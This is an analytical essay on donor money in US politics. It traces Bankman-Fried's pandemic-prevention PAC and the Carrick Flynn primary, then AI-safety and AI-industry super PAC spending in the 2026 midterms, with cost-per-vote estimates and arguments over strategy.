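Bankman-Fried had founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and was one of the best-known supporters of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how people can do the most good with their money and careers. MIT Technology Review's *Inside effective altruism, where the far future counts a lot more* (2022) describes pandemic preparedness as a pillar of longtermism, a strain of the movement that gives great weight to people who will live in the far future. A pandemic much worse than COVID-19 could affect all of those future people, so longtermists will spend a lot to reduce the risk even slightly.

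Gabe Bankman-Fried, a former congressional aide, started Guarding Against Pandemics in 2020 as a 501(c)(4), and Sam was a major funder. Its fundraising post, *Guarding Against Pandemics* (2021), argued that governments could spend far more on prevention than private donors could, and that hardly anyone was lobbying them to do it. COVID-19 had made politicians more willing to act, but the group expected that willingness to fade.

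The group wanted Congress to put $30 billion towards the Biden administration's $65 billion plan. It bought advertising and hired lobbyists (26, according to *Gabe Bankman-Fried*, a hostile profile by InfluenceWatch).

The group also backed ballot measures. Denver voters rejected a tax for pandemic research in 2021. The group then put $12 million into a proposed California measure, and Dustin Moskovitz's philanthropy added $9.5 million, but the measure never came to a vote. The combined $21.5 million nearly matched the cost of all the election advertising that made Bankman-Fried famous in politics.

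### Protect Our Future

The super PAC Protect Our Future began work in January 2022. It raised $28.5 million and spent $28.2 million that year, according to ProPublica's *Protect Our Future Pac*. Fox Business' *Here are the Dems who benefited from the left-wing PAC* reports that about $27 million came from Bankman-Fried. Guarding Against Pandemics endorsed candidates in both parties, and Protect Our Future then chose some of the endorsed Democrats to support, according to NBC News' *Brothers behind Democrats' 'crypto PAC' say they're actually pandemic-focused*.

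The brothers thought the cause lacked champions. In VanderHart (2022), *What does a crypto tycoon want with Oregon’s new congressional district?*, Gabe says that everyone in Congress was supportive but few would champion the issue. A member who put pandemics first might therefore matter more than another supportive vote. Sam thought primaries were the cheapest place to find such people, because little money usually went into them.

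### Carrick Flynn in Oregon's 6th District

Carrick Flynn seemed an ideal candidate to champion pandemic preparedness. He had studied pandemic risk since 2015 and helped write a policy that became part of a White House proposal. He had also grown up poor in rural Oregon, lost his home to a flood and won a scholarship that led to Yale Law School. But he had never held office, had moved back to Oregon only in 2020, and had voted in just two elections since turning 18.

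Oregon had gained a House seat, so the May 2022 Democratic primary for it had no incumbent. Flynn faced eight other candidates, including Andrea Salinas, a state legislator. In February the head of pandemic grantmaking at Open Philanthropy, writing in a personal capacity, urged other effective altruists to give Flynn the legal maximum (ASB (2022), *The best $5,800 I’ve ever donated (to pandemic prevention)*). The grantmaker wrote that donating made sense for anyone who thought a Flynn victory would do more good than giving $50 million to charity.

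Protect Our Future began advertising for Flynn later that month and eventually spent $10.45 million supporting him. A researcher at OpenSecrets, which tracks political money, called that total several times the previous record for one group in a House primary, according to Protos' *Sam Bankman-Fried learns crypto donations don’t always win elections*. The ads presented Flynn as a friend to seniors and a job creator. Even his website put pandemics below jobs and health care, which suggests his campaign didn't expect the issue to win many votes.

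Local Democrats resented the money. They became much angrier in April, when House Majority PAC, a super PAC close to the Democratic leadership in Congress that rarely took sides in primaries, bought about $1 million of ads for Flynn. Six of his rivals protested jointly, and Jeff Merkley, one of Oregon's senators, called the decision "flat-out wrong". BOLD PAC, which supports Hispanic Democrats, then began spending in support of Salinas.

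Voters found it hard to learn who was funding the support for Flynn. A new committee called Justice Unites Us said its purpose was to support Asian Americans in politics, but it spent $846,000 on Flynn, who is white. All of its money came from Protect Our Future, which it didn't have to report until after the primary. It then named the wrong donor and blamed a typo, according to Willamette Week's *Three Political Action Committees Supporting Democratic Candidate Carrick Flynn*. Bankman-Fried also gave $6 million to House Majority PAC. Rivals suspected that the money was in exchange for the PAC's support of Flynn, but nobody has proved this.

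In the last week, Protect Our Future spent $935,705 attacking Salinas, the only Democrat it opposed. One ad called her a drug company lobbyist. A commenter on Daniel Eth's Effective Altruism Forum post, *Some potential lessons from Carrick’s Congressional bid* (2022), checked the ad's sources. The best support they could find was that a company managing prescription drug benefits had been one of Salinas's 11 lobbying clients in 2014 and had later given her $250. Oregonians vote by post, so some had already returned their ballots when the attacks began.

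Flynn came second with 13,052 of 70,979 votes, or 18.4%, according to the official *May 17, 2022, Primary Election Abstract of Votes*. Most reports used the 19% figure from early returns. Salinas won the primary with 26,101 votes, or 36.8%. She won the seat that November by less than 3 points, so the attack ads had risked weakening the Democratic nominee in a close district.

### What a vote for Flynn cost

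The cost per vote depends on which spending is included. The figures for all outside money come from *Early spending research and Carrick Flynn* (2022), another forum post.

| Spending counted | Total | Per vote for Flynn |
|---|---|---|
| Protect Our Future's support | $10.5 million | $801 |
| All outside support for Flynn | $12.3 million | $945 |
| Outside support plus attacks on Salinas | $13.3 million | $1,016 |

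Outside groups spent $1.7 million supporting Salinas, or about $65 for each of her votes.

These averages are a poor measure of the money's effect because they count every vote for Flynn as one won by ads. Two of his rivals, a doctor and an engineer, each got about 5,600 votes. If Flynn would have got the same number without outside help, the $13.3 million added about 7,450 votes at $1,780 each. If he would have got almost no votes without it, each added vote cost close to the $1,016 in the table.

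The returns also probably fell quickly, which an average doesn't show. The first ads made an unknown candidate familiar, but by spring, viewers could see three Flynn ads in an hour. The last few million dollars may have won almost no votes, or even lost some by making people suspicious. In one poll, 26% of voters had an unfavourable opinion of Flynn, compared with 7% for Salinas.

For a donor trying to elect someone to Congress, the more useful figure is the cost divided by the increase in the chance of winning. If the money raised Flynn's chance in the primary from nearly zero to 30%, and the nominee then had an 80% chance in November, it bought a 24% chance of a seat, at about $55 million per expected seat. Someone who thought Flynn could secure billions for pandemic prevention could defend that price even after he lost. The weak assumptions are that the money raised his chance in the primary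 to 30% and that one new member could secure so much funding.

### The other 17 candidates

Protect Our Future supported 18 candidates in House primaries, according to ProPublica's *Protect Our Future Pac Independent Expenditures*. These ten received the most:

| Candidate | PAC's support | Position before the vote | Primary result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carrick Flynn, Oregon | $10.45m | Never held office | Lost |
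| Lucy McBath, Georgia | $1.92m | In Congress, facing another sitting member | Won |
| Jasmine Crockett, Texas | $1.45m | State legislator with the retiring member's support | Won |
| Adam Hollier, Michigan | $1.06m | State senator | Lost |
| Valerie Foushee, North Carolina | $1.04m | State senator favoured by party leaders | Won |
| Shontel Brown, Ohio | $1.01m | In Congress | Won |
| Robert Garcia, California | $1.00m | Mayor of Long Beach | Won |
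| Morgan McGarvey, Kentucky | $0.97m | Democratic leader in the state Senate | Won |
| Maxwell Frost, Florida | $0.96m | Activist, never held office | Won |
| Joshua Lafazan, New York | $0.71m | County legislator | Lost |

Fifteen of the PAC's 18 candidates won their primaries, and 13 were in Congress the following January. But like Fairshake in 2026, the PAC did much worse when measured by dollars than by candidates. More than half of its advertising money went into the three races it lost.

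Most of the winners would probably have won anyway. Willamette Week's *Where Else Sam Bankman-Fried Has Scattered His Cryptocurrency Fortune* describes a list of incumbents, party favourites and leading fundraisers. The PAC even spent about $200,000 on Jesús García, an Illinois congressman with no primary opponent. Frost's win is the best case that the PAC's money made a difference, because he was 25, had never held office and beat a state senator by about 10 points. But he was also a known local activist with support from unions and gun-control groups, and the PAC spent less than a tenth as much on him as on Flynn.

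There is little sign that any of the winners became the champion the brothers wanted. The PAC's spokesman said that all of its candidates were interested in preparing for pandemics. The Hill's *Mystery PAC backed by crypto billionaire wants to stop next COVID* gives examples, such as a section of McGarvey's platform and McBath's efforts to fund the Atlanta-based Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Robert Garcia later sat on a House panel that investigated the response to COVID-19. But no bill led by one of the 13 appears to have changed pandemic policy, and important parts of the main federal preparedness law expired in September 2023, while they were in office. They were Democrats in a Republican-controlled House, so even a committed champion would have struggled.

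### What Congress funded

The $30 billion request was in trouble before the PAC existed. By August 2021 Democrats were reportedly considering cutting $25 billion from it (Common Dreams, *'Stunning': Democrats Considering Major Cuts to Future Pandemic Preparedness*, 2021). Their main spending bill, the Build Back Better Act, ended up with $2.7 billion for pandemic preparation, according to *Preventing pandemics requires funding* by IFP, a think tank that supports science spending. Senator Joe Manchin blocked the bill that December, and the Inflation Reduction Act, which replaced it, had no money for the plan.

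Congress passed the PREVENT Pandemics Act in December 2022 as part of a larger budget law. The act created a permanent White House office for pandemic policy and gave health agencies new duties, but it came with far less than $30 billion. Patty Murray and Richard Burr, the senior Democrat and Republican on the Senate's health committee, sponsored it. The advocates' lobbying may have helped, but the new members their PAC had supported played no part in passing the bill because they hadn't yet taken office. In 2025 the Trump administration left the new office with almost no staff.

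The American Prospect predicted during the negotiations in Congress that pandemic prevention would be among the first things cut when Democrats had to shrink the bill, because no group of voters was demanding it. A former Biden official later gave much the same explanation. A champion in Congress could have kept raising the subject, but would still have had to ask colleagues to give up money that their own voters wanted for something else.

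### Arguments over why Flynn lost

Eth blamed Flynn's inexperience more than the money. Opponents had also called the PAC's other candidates tools of the crypto industry, but the charge mostly didn't hurt those with a record in office. Eth thought Flynn would probably have won if he had held local office first. Jeff Kaufman, who had donated to Flynn, reached a similar view in *Coming Around To Political Donations* (2026). He now looks for candidates whom local voters have already elected to an office.

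A local Democratic official who replied to Eth thought the campaign had ignored the clearest warning, which was Flynn's lack of local donors. Federal records listed fewer than ten Oregonians outside his family as donors to him, while Salinas had more than 750 contributions from within the state. The official said voters still didn't know what Flynn had done or would do, despite all the ads. She thought the effective altruists would have achieved more by taking their case to Salinas.

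The amount of money probably made these weaknesses worse. *Early spending research and Carrick Flynn* applied a 2017 study by the political scientist Adam Bonica, which found that the candidate who raises the most early money usually wins a contested primary. Flynn's share of the money implied a roughly 85% chance of winning. But early money normally comes from people who know the candidate or expect them to win, and most of Flynn's came from one man who had never met him. The post suggested giving more candidates enough to get started, but keeping each amount too small to cause a scandal.

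The journalist Matthew Yglesias thought Flynn had been unlucky. In a comment on Eth's post, he argued that BOLD PAC joined the race only because Salinas was its one good chance that year to add a Hispanic Democrat to the House. Another commenter replied that BOLD PAC first spent money ten days after House Majority PAC backed Flynn. The dates favour the second explanation, that the effort to help Flynn drew more spending against him.

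Voters' suspicion of the crypto industry was reasonable, even if Flynn had nothing to do with it. Bankman-Fried had given $2 million to an industry PAC, and its affiliate supported several of the same candidates as Protect Our Future, including Crockett. An opinion piece in The Washington Times (2022) called his giving run-of-the-mill influence. His long involvement in effective altruism, and his choice to spend the most on a pandemic specialist who avoided talking about crypto, suggest he was sincere about pandemics. But whatever his motive, the members of Congress deciding how to regulate his company knew who had paid for the ads.

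Some effective altruists thought their colleagues were reading too much into the defeat. One, commenting on *Choosing causes re Flynn for Oregon* (2022), warned against changing course because of "one highly uncertain datapoint". A good bet can lose, so one defeat doesn't show that donors should never back candidates who share their priorities. But the warning is less convincing when applied to the campaign's reliance on advertising. Flynn's side had seven times as much outside money as Salinas's and got half as many votes, which is strong evidence that advertising can't replace local support.

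*EA shouldn't try to exercise direct political power* (2022) raised a more basic objection, arguing that even a victory would have done little for the pandemic plan and that donors should try to influence people already in office. The PREVENT Pandemics Act gives this some support, because its sponsors already ran the relevant committee.

### The collapse of FTX

In early November 2022 FTX's customers rushed to withdraw their money, and the company couldn't pay them. A rival exchange offered to buy it, then backed out after inspecting its books. FTX filed for bankruptcy within days. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud in 2023, and a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison.

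Prosecutors said Bankman-Fried had used more than $100 million of customers' money for political donations. PowerMap's *Protect Our Future PAC* describes the PAC's $27 million as part of that stolen money. Two other FTX executives, Nishad Singh and Ryan Salame, pleaded guilty to breaking campaign finance law. Singh had given Protect Our Future $1 million, according to FactCheck.org's *Protect Our Future PAC* (2022).

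FTX's new managers asked politicians to return the company's money. Many had already given the donations to charity, but the managers warned that doing so wouldn't protect them from a claim. Candidates couldn't return the money Protect Our Future had spent supporting them because they had never received it, but they still had to explain why a man accused of fraud had backed them.

Bankman-Fried then further damaged his reputation for openness by saying in an interview that he had hidden his gifts to Republicans because reporters would have been furious. He said he had given Republicans about as much as Democrats (Quiroz-Gutierrez (2022), *Sam Bankman-Fried says he donated just as many millions to Republicans*). The secret gifts may have won him access to Republicans, but they couldn't show the public that the cause had support in both parties.

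Gabe Bankman-Fried resigned from Guarding Against Pandemics, which had lost its main funder. FTX's collapse also hurt charities that had nothing to do with elections. Effective Ventures, which housed several of effective altruism's best-known organisations, agreed to return about $27 million to FTX's creditors.

Recipients of Bankman-Fried's money could not easily have detected his fraud, but their dependence on one donor was visible from the start. He supplied about 95% of Protect Our Future's money, a much larger share than Everytown got from Bloomberg. His estimated fortune of $21 billion was tied up in a young company in a volatile industry. In May 2022 he talked of spending $1 billion on the 2024 elections, and six months later he had no money to spend. Hundreds of smaller donors had given directly to Flynn. When some of the same people returned to politics over AI safety, they again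 relied partly on capped gifts from many individuals.

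## AI safety money in the 2026 US midterms

Donors who spent money on AI safety in the 2026 midterms had rich, organised opponents, unlike Sam Bankman-Fried's pandemic campaign, which had no organised opposition. The donors wanted laws requiring companies to test their most powerful AI systems for dangers such as large-scale cyberattacks, and letting governments check the results. A rival network, financed mainly by technology investors and executives, wanted lighter rules. The largest safety network put more than half of its election spending into one House primary and lost it. The safety side won more races than it lost in November, but Democrats in general did very well that month.

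### Who paid for the safety side

The largest safety network, Public First, consists of a 501(c)(4) called Public First Action and three super PACs. According to Citation Needed, White's newsletter, the former Democratic congressman Brad Carson leads Jobs and Democracy, which supports Democrats, and the former Republican congressman Chris Stewart leads Defending Our Values, which supports Republicans. The third super PAC, also called Public First, passes money to the other two.

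The largest known donor is a company, Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models. It gave Public First Action $20 million in February and another $20 million in July, and says that neither gift may be used to influence the election of any candidate (Anthropic 2026). Critics suspect Anthropic of promoting policies that would help its business. Its position differs from the crypto industry's because the laws it asks for, which include fines and a way for governments to block dangerous models, would bind Anthropic too. But smaller rivals may find such laws harder to afford, so Anthropic's support for them doesn't settle whether its motive is commercial.

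Anthropic's staff also gave their own money. The Public First super PAC had raised $4.91 million by 30 September, according to Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026). About $3.2 million of that came from people at Anthropic, including $1 million from its chief executive, Dario Amodei. Many of these donors have worried about AI risk for years, but they also work for a company that the laws would affect, so their giving is philanthropy with a conflict of interest. The $500,000 from Michael Cohen, an AI policy researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, is a clearer case of philanthropy.

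Hard money was a separate, smaller source of funding. Transformer's *AI safety’s ‘hard money’ may be its secret weapon in the midterms* reports that Anthropic employees had made 302 donations, worth more than $880,000, by the end of March. About 70 people gave an average of $12,500 each, spread over several campaigns. OpenAI employees gave more than $300,000, and many of the largest donors among them seemed to work on safety. Anthropic employees gave the most to two state legislators who had written AI safety laws, Alex Bores in New York ($186,000) and Scott Wiener in California (over $110,000).

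Two smaller groups campaigned more directly against the industry. Guardrails Alliance, which describes itself as a group of workers and activists, spent $612,000 against an industry-backed Republican House candidate in North Carolina. Tomorrow Together supports candidates who want to regulate both AI and data centers. Chris Larsen, a crypto billionaire, also financed You Can Push Back, a super PAC that worked mainly on AI regulation.

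### Checking the $63 million total

Public First puts its midterm effort at $63 million, but the filings of its three super PACs account for less than half of that.

| Super PAC | Raised by 30 September | Of which from Public First Action | Independent expenditures by 1 December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs and Democracy | $20.7m | $15.4m | $18.5m |
| Defending Our Values | $8.4m | $7.9m | $7.9m |
| Public First | $4.9m | $1.0m | none |
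| Total, without transfers among the three | $29.7m | $24.3m | $26.4m |

The figures for the two party arms come from Transformer's tracker and *Defending Our Values PAC* (2026). Adding up the "raised" column would count about $4.4 million twice, because the Public First super PAC gave that much to the other two.

That leaves about $37 million. Public First Action doesn't have to tell the FEC what it spends on lobbying, polling or ads that discuss policy without urging a vote. Anthropic's $40 million could pay only for work of that kind, so a gap of about this size is expected. The $63 million figure is therefore plausible, but outsiders can't check it.

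The super PACs' post-election reports, due on 3 December, cover money up to 23 November and name donors from October onwards. They can't account for the missing money either, because it belongs to a nonprofit that doesn't file such reports. The table already includes nearly all of the super PACs' large independent expenditures, which they must report within a day or two.

### The dispute over undisclosed donors

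The table also shows that $24.3 million of the super PACs' money, about four-fifths of the total, came from a nonprofit that doesn't name its donors. Anthropic barred the use of its gifts in elections, so that money must have come from other, undisclosed donors.

Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* criticised the arrangement when the sum was only $5.5 million, noting that Public First Action's top demand of AI companies is accountability and transparency. Leading the Future, the industry's super PAC, named all its donors, but it also funds a nonprofit that doesn't name its own. Transformer is hard to dismiss as hostile because its main funder, Coefficient Giving, has long supported AI safety work. Public First Action declined to comment on its donors. Cohen, who had given openly, told Transformer that the structure "seems pretty standard".

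Cohen is right that many groups do this, and donors may have good reasons to avoid publicity. But the secrecy makes it impossible to tell how much of Public First's election money was philanthropy. Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (June 2026) cites a person familiar with the matter as saying that Anthropic had given only its first $20 million by then. If both figures are right, about $60 million had come from others. Some of that could be from retired engineers and some from people with large holdings in AI companies, and those donations should be described differently.

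Anthropic's restriction also limits election spending less than it seems to, because when a company pays for a group's lobbying and public education, the group can put more of its other money into elections.

Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) makes little distinction between the two networks. It counts Anthropic's gifts together with those of OpenAI's leaders and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, for a total of over $180 million. The watchdog wants rules that would reveal the original source of such money. A complaint accused Leading the Future's two party arms of hiding who received over 90% of their spending by paying newly formed Delaware companies.

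### Leading the Future

Leading the Future launched in August 2025, and its opponents founded Public First some months later to counter it. Fortune (2025) reported that Leading the Future hoped to repeat Fairshake's success and that one of its leaders, Josh Vlasto, was also a Fairshake spokesman. Andreessen and Horowitz had each given it $25 million by the end of March 2026, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, had each given $12.5 million, according to Transformer's tracker. Citation Needed reports that the network has raised $80.8 million and spent $37.3 million on independent expenditures. That spending is about 40% more than Public First's.

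The networks disagree mainly over preemption, in which a federal law would override state laws on AI. Leading the Future wants one national framework. Public First's allies have fought preemption because states have passed the strongest AI laws so far. A CNBC article republished by Rep. Lieu's office warns against treating this as a contest between supporters and opponents of regulation, since both networks accept some safeguards and agree on protecting children online.

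Few voters would have learned any of this from the ads. Koltai (2026), in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, analysed more than 300 online video campaigns. One of Leading the Future's committees praised a Utah Democrat for having "fought back against MAGA", while another AI-funded ad called a Texas Republican a "MAGA warrior". Fairshake's ads had similarly avoided mentioning crypto.

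### New York's 12th District

The two networks fought hardest over a safe Democratic seat in Manhattan, where Jerry Nadler was retiring. One candidate, state assemblymember Alex Bores, was the main author of New York's RAISE Act, which requires developers of the most advanced AI to have safety plans and report serious incidents. Leading the Future made him its first big target. If he lost, other legislators might hesitate to write AI laws.

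Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Bores, and Public First spent $15.03 million supporting him. DREAM NYC, a super PAC that started with $50,000 from an Anthropic employee, also supported Bores. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge 2026) gives a slightly lower combined figure for the two networks, $21.3 million, which was 42% of their primary spending that year.

On 23 June Bores finished second to Micah Lasher, another state assemblymember and a former aide to Michael Bloomberg. Fortune (2026) reports that Lasher had been the favourite and benefited from $10 million from Bloomberg. Including that money, Bores faced about $18 million in opposing spending and had $15 million in support. Neither side had much of an advantage in advertising, so we can learn little from the race about what either network's money could have done against a less well-funded opponent.

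The industry's attacks may have helped Bores. He was polling in single digits before they began, according to an article reprinted by Encode, an AI policy group. WYSU (2026) concluded that the ads, mailers and texts seemed mainly to have raised his profile in a crowded field. If so, spending by both Public First and Leading the Future helped him for a while, and no poll can separate the two effects.

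If Public First's $15 million raised Bores's chance of winning by 25 percentage points, which is a generous guess, it paid $60 million per expected seat, slightly more than the comparable guess for Carrick Flynn in 2022. It also had less to gain than a full seat, because Lasher, who won, had co-sponsored the RAISE Act, wanted to pause data center construction, and would probably vote for most of the same laws as Bores. Bores would have brought more expertise and perhaps more energy, but $15 million is a lot to spend for that difference.

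The better defence of the spending is that if Leading the Future had beaten Bores without a fight, it could have claimed a deterrent reputation like Fairshake's after Katie Porter's defeat. Carson said he would welcome another such contest because "we think it raised AI safety as a salient issue". In the same article, Adam Kovacevich of the technology trade group Chamber of Progress called this spin and implied that the spending had failed.

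Later events support Carson more than Kovacevich, at least on deterrence. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) reported no sign that future candidates would back away from AI safety. By Sledge's count, only 5% of the AI networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October. Leading the Future put most of its autumn money into safe seats. Sledge thinks the New York primary led the industry to keep a lower profile, but public anger about data centers was also growing and could have had that effect by itself.

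### The general election

By Bloomberg News' count, Public First's side won 10 of its 17 general-election races. Most of its Democrats won and most of its Republicans lost. These are some of the races where AI groups on either side spent money:

| Race | Safety groups' spending | Industry groups' spending | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado 8th District | $0.60m against Gabe Evans (R); $0.98m for Manny Rutinel (D) in the primary | – | Rutinel won |
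| Alabama 2nd District | $0.96m for Rhett Marques (R) in the primary | – | Marques lost |
| Nebraska, Senate | $0.26m for Pete Ricketts (R) in the primary | – | Ricketts won |
| North Carolina 1st District | $0.61m against Laurie Buckhout (R) | $0.51m for Buckhout in the primary | Buckhout lost |
| South Carolina, Senate | – | $4.8m for Darline Graham (R) | Graham lost |

Most of the figures come from White. The South Carolina figure comes from Stan's *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026) and is somewhat higher than White's first count of $4.1 million.

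Party explains these results much better than AI money does. Franzen (2026), in *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*, reports that Democrats took at least seven Senate seats and more than two dozen House seats from Republicans. Stan cites a Fortune tally in which most Republicans supported by either AI camp in the closest races lost. So did four Senate candidates supported by a third AI group, the conservative Alliance for a Better Future.

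Public First was badly placed for such a year. Apart from the money for Bores, it spent $3.5 million through its Democratic arm and $7.9 million through its Republican one. That was a reasonable choice for a group that wanted allies in both parties, and nobody could have been sure of the wave when the primaries began. But it means that Public First's ten wins out of 17 are no better a measure of impact than Fairshake's 92% win rate.

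Colorado is the most plausible case of the money making a difference, because Evans had won his seat by less than a point in 2024. Research on television advertising in Senate races implies a current price of roughly $275 a vote, so $600,000 would gain about 2,200 votes, or about 0.7 points in a race with 300,000 voters. A national swing of several points would have beaten Evans anyway. The primary money for Rutinel may have done more, since it helped determine which Democrat would benefit from the swing, but it came from Larsen's committee rather than from Public First.

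A comment under Transformer's article on undisclosed donors raised a different objection, that Public First had paid to elect Trump loyalists with no real commitment to AI safety. Public First would presumably answer that a bill needs Republican votes, whoever casts them. How Ricketts and the other surviving Republicans it backed vote in the next Congress will be a better test of that spending than how many of them won.

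Tomorrow Together won all six races it entered, according to *AISN #85*, a Center for AI Safety newsletter (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). That record is weak evidence that its spending affected the results.

### How much voters cared about AI

Hiscott and Hendrycks report that 56% of voters in an exit poll rated AI and data centers as a crucial or major factor in their choice for Congress. No other cause in this history, except perhaps crime, has drawn nearly as much concern, but the question makes the figure look more impressive than it is. Voters could name as many major factors as they liked, and more of them chose government corruption, the cost of living and the war with Iran. The poll also combined AI with data centers, so someone worried about electricity bills and someone worried about losing control of AI would have given the same answer.

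Candidates raised the subject in their own ads, which is a stronger sign of its salience. Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) counted 136 races for Congress or governor in which ads for Democrats attacked the technology industry or promised to hold it to account. It found just two ads that mentioned Big Tech between 2020 and 2024. Tech Oversight campaigns for tougher regulation and used a broad definition, but even half that number would be a big change. In Texas, Gina Hinojosa unseated the Republican governor after promising an immediate halt to new data centers. *The AI backlash needs a plan* (Newton, 2026) reports that Sherrod Brown called his opponent in Ohio "the face of data centers".

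The clearest evidence comes from local ballot measures. Voters rejected data centers in 40 of 41 measures on 3 November, according to Stan. People voting on a single question couldn't have been thinking mainly about Trump, and such consistent results across so many places are hard to attribute to one party's supporters.

Hashim (2026) concludes in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that AI didn't seem to decide people's votes except in those measures and some local races, which fits the poll. Democrats gained ground in states and districts with very different exposure to data centers, and voters had plenty of other reasons to vote against Republicans.

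### Whether anger about data centers helps safety laws

The voters who rejected data centers were not necessarily voting for AI safety. In a Gallup poll cited by Campaign Legal Center, 70% of Americans opposed building one in their area, mainly out of concern for the environment and their quality of life. A law that made companies test their models for dangerous abilities would do nothing about noise, water or electricity prices. Tech Oversight found that the most common themes in the ads were living costs and corruption. Only a few candidates warned about AI's dangers.

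A politician who won by opposing data centers can keep that promise without acting on AI safety. Voters who supported local bans may be satisfied once construction stops. The defeat of California's Proposition 23 in 2010 similarly left it unclear what voters thought of climate policy.

The anger could still help in two ways. First, it makes the industry's support a liability, as Graham found when her opponent called her "Data Center Darline", and politicians with less to gain from AI companies are freer to regulate them. Second, it draws public attention to AI rules, and industries usually have the most influence over technical rules when the public isn't paying attention. Neither effect requires voters to understand AI safety, but someone else has to turn their general dislike of AI companies into a specific bill, which could just as easily be about electricity prices.

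Limits on data centers could also affect AI development directly. Hashim cites a Goldman Sachs warning that short-term bans might affect about 45% of the planned growth in American capacity. Some people who worry about AI would welcome the delay, but it would be a side effect of local politics and wouldn't make existing systems any safer.

### One channel or many

Anton Leicht, who writes about the politics of AI, thinks the safety movement is relying too much on one network. *The Flood*, which he wrote after the New York primary, begins with the premise that Anthropic and OpenAI employees will soon become very rich as their companies go public. He expects that many will want to spend money on AI policy but will find only a few organisations able to use it.

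Leicht first argues that concentrated money attracts opposition. If a handful of related groups represent AI safety, opponents can easily describe them, raise money against them and attack anyone they support. Opponents also don't need to match the groups' spending. In New York, $8.1 million from Leading the Future helped produce a stalemate against $15 million from Public First. Leicht adds that congressional leaders had begun advising members to avoid the subject, and that some early donors felt they had only made consultants rich.

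He also argues that different politicians need different messengers. A populist on the left may refuse to deal with any group with ties to an AI company. A pro-technology moderate may accept a narrow safety law but not want to be seen with the usual supporters of regulation. An unconventional Republican won't listen to a donor from the Democratic establishment. A bill that needs 60 Senate votes will need support from several of these camps.

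Relying on one network also commits the movement to one legislative strategy. In the summer of 2026, Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, published a draft bill called the Great American AI Act. It would have made the most ambitious state safety laws federal law and strengthened the government's AI testing centre, but also overridden many state laws. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group connected to Public First, ran ads against Trahan. Leicht doubts the bill would have passed anyway. He worries more that other politicians will now be afraid to propose compromises, and that the movement's allies in labour unions and child-safety groups would never accept giving up state laws in exchange for safety rules.

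Leicht therefore wants many organisations with different politics, each able to take some of the money. He accepts that they would sometimes fight each other and that funders would lose control over tactics. He also thinks they would take time to build, because people in Washington distrust newcomers who spend freely. For that reason, he thinks donors should say what they want to fund before their companies go public.

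The case for concentrating the money is that Democrats will probably lead on regulating technology, and they can't win against labour, child-safety groups, industry and public opinion all at once. On this view, a donor should join the coalition that can actually pass something, or spend the money on malaria nets instead. Legislators are also more likely to fear, or count on, one group with $60 million than twelve groups with $5 million each.

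Leicht replies that extra money achieves less and less once politicians know what to say about AI and have some reason to say it. The New York race and most research on general elections support him. The race is weaker evidence that concentrated safety money provokes opposition, because the industry's network came first and Public First was partly a response to it. Bores would probably have been a target however many safety groups there were. Spreading the money across more channels might also make little difference to opponents if the same few hundred employees of AI companies were funding them all. Leicht's argument is strongest on messengers, because another $15 million of ads in Manhattan won't give a Republican senator the reason he or she needs to support a safety bill.

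### Whether any law has followed

The members elected in November take office in January 2027, so the elections cannot yet have led to any federal law. New York's RAISE Act and California's SB 53, Wiener's law on the most powerful AI models, passed before any of this money reached a candidate.

Hashim thinks strong federal legislation is now much more likely. On his early count, Democrats could have as many as 56 seats in the Senate and 261 in the House. They would still need at least four Republican senators to end debate on a bill. Revell (2026) points out in *How Democrats’ midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI* that President Trump can also veto anything Congress passes. On Hashim's count, overriding a veto would take 11 Republicans in the Senate and 29 in the House.
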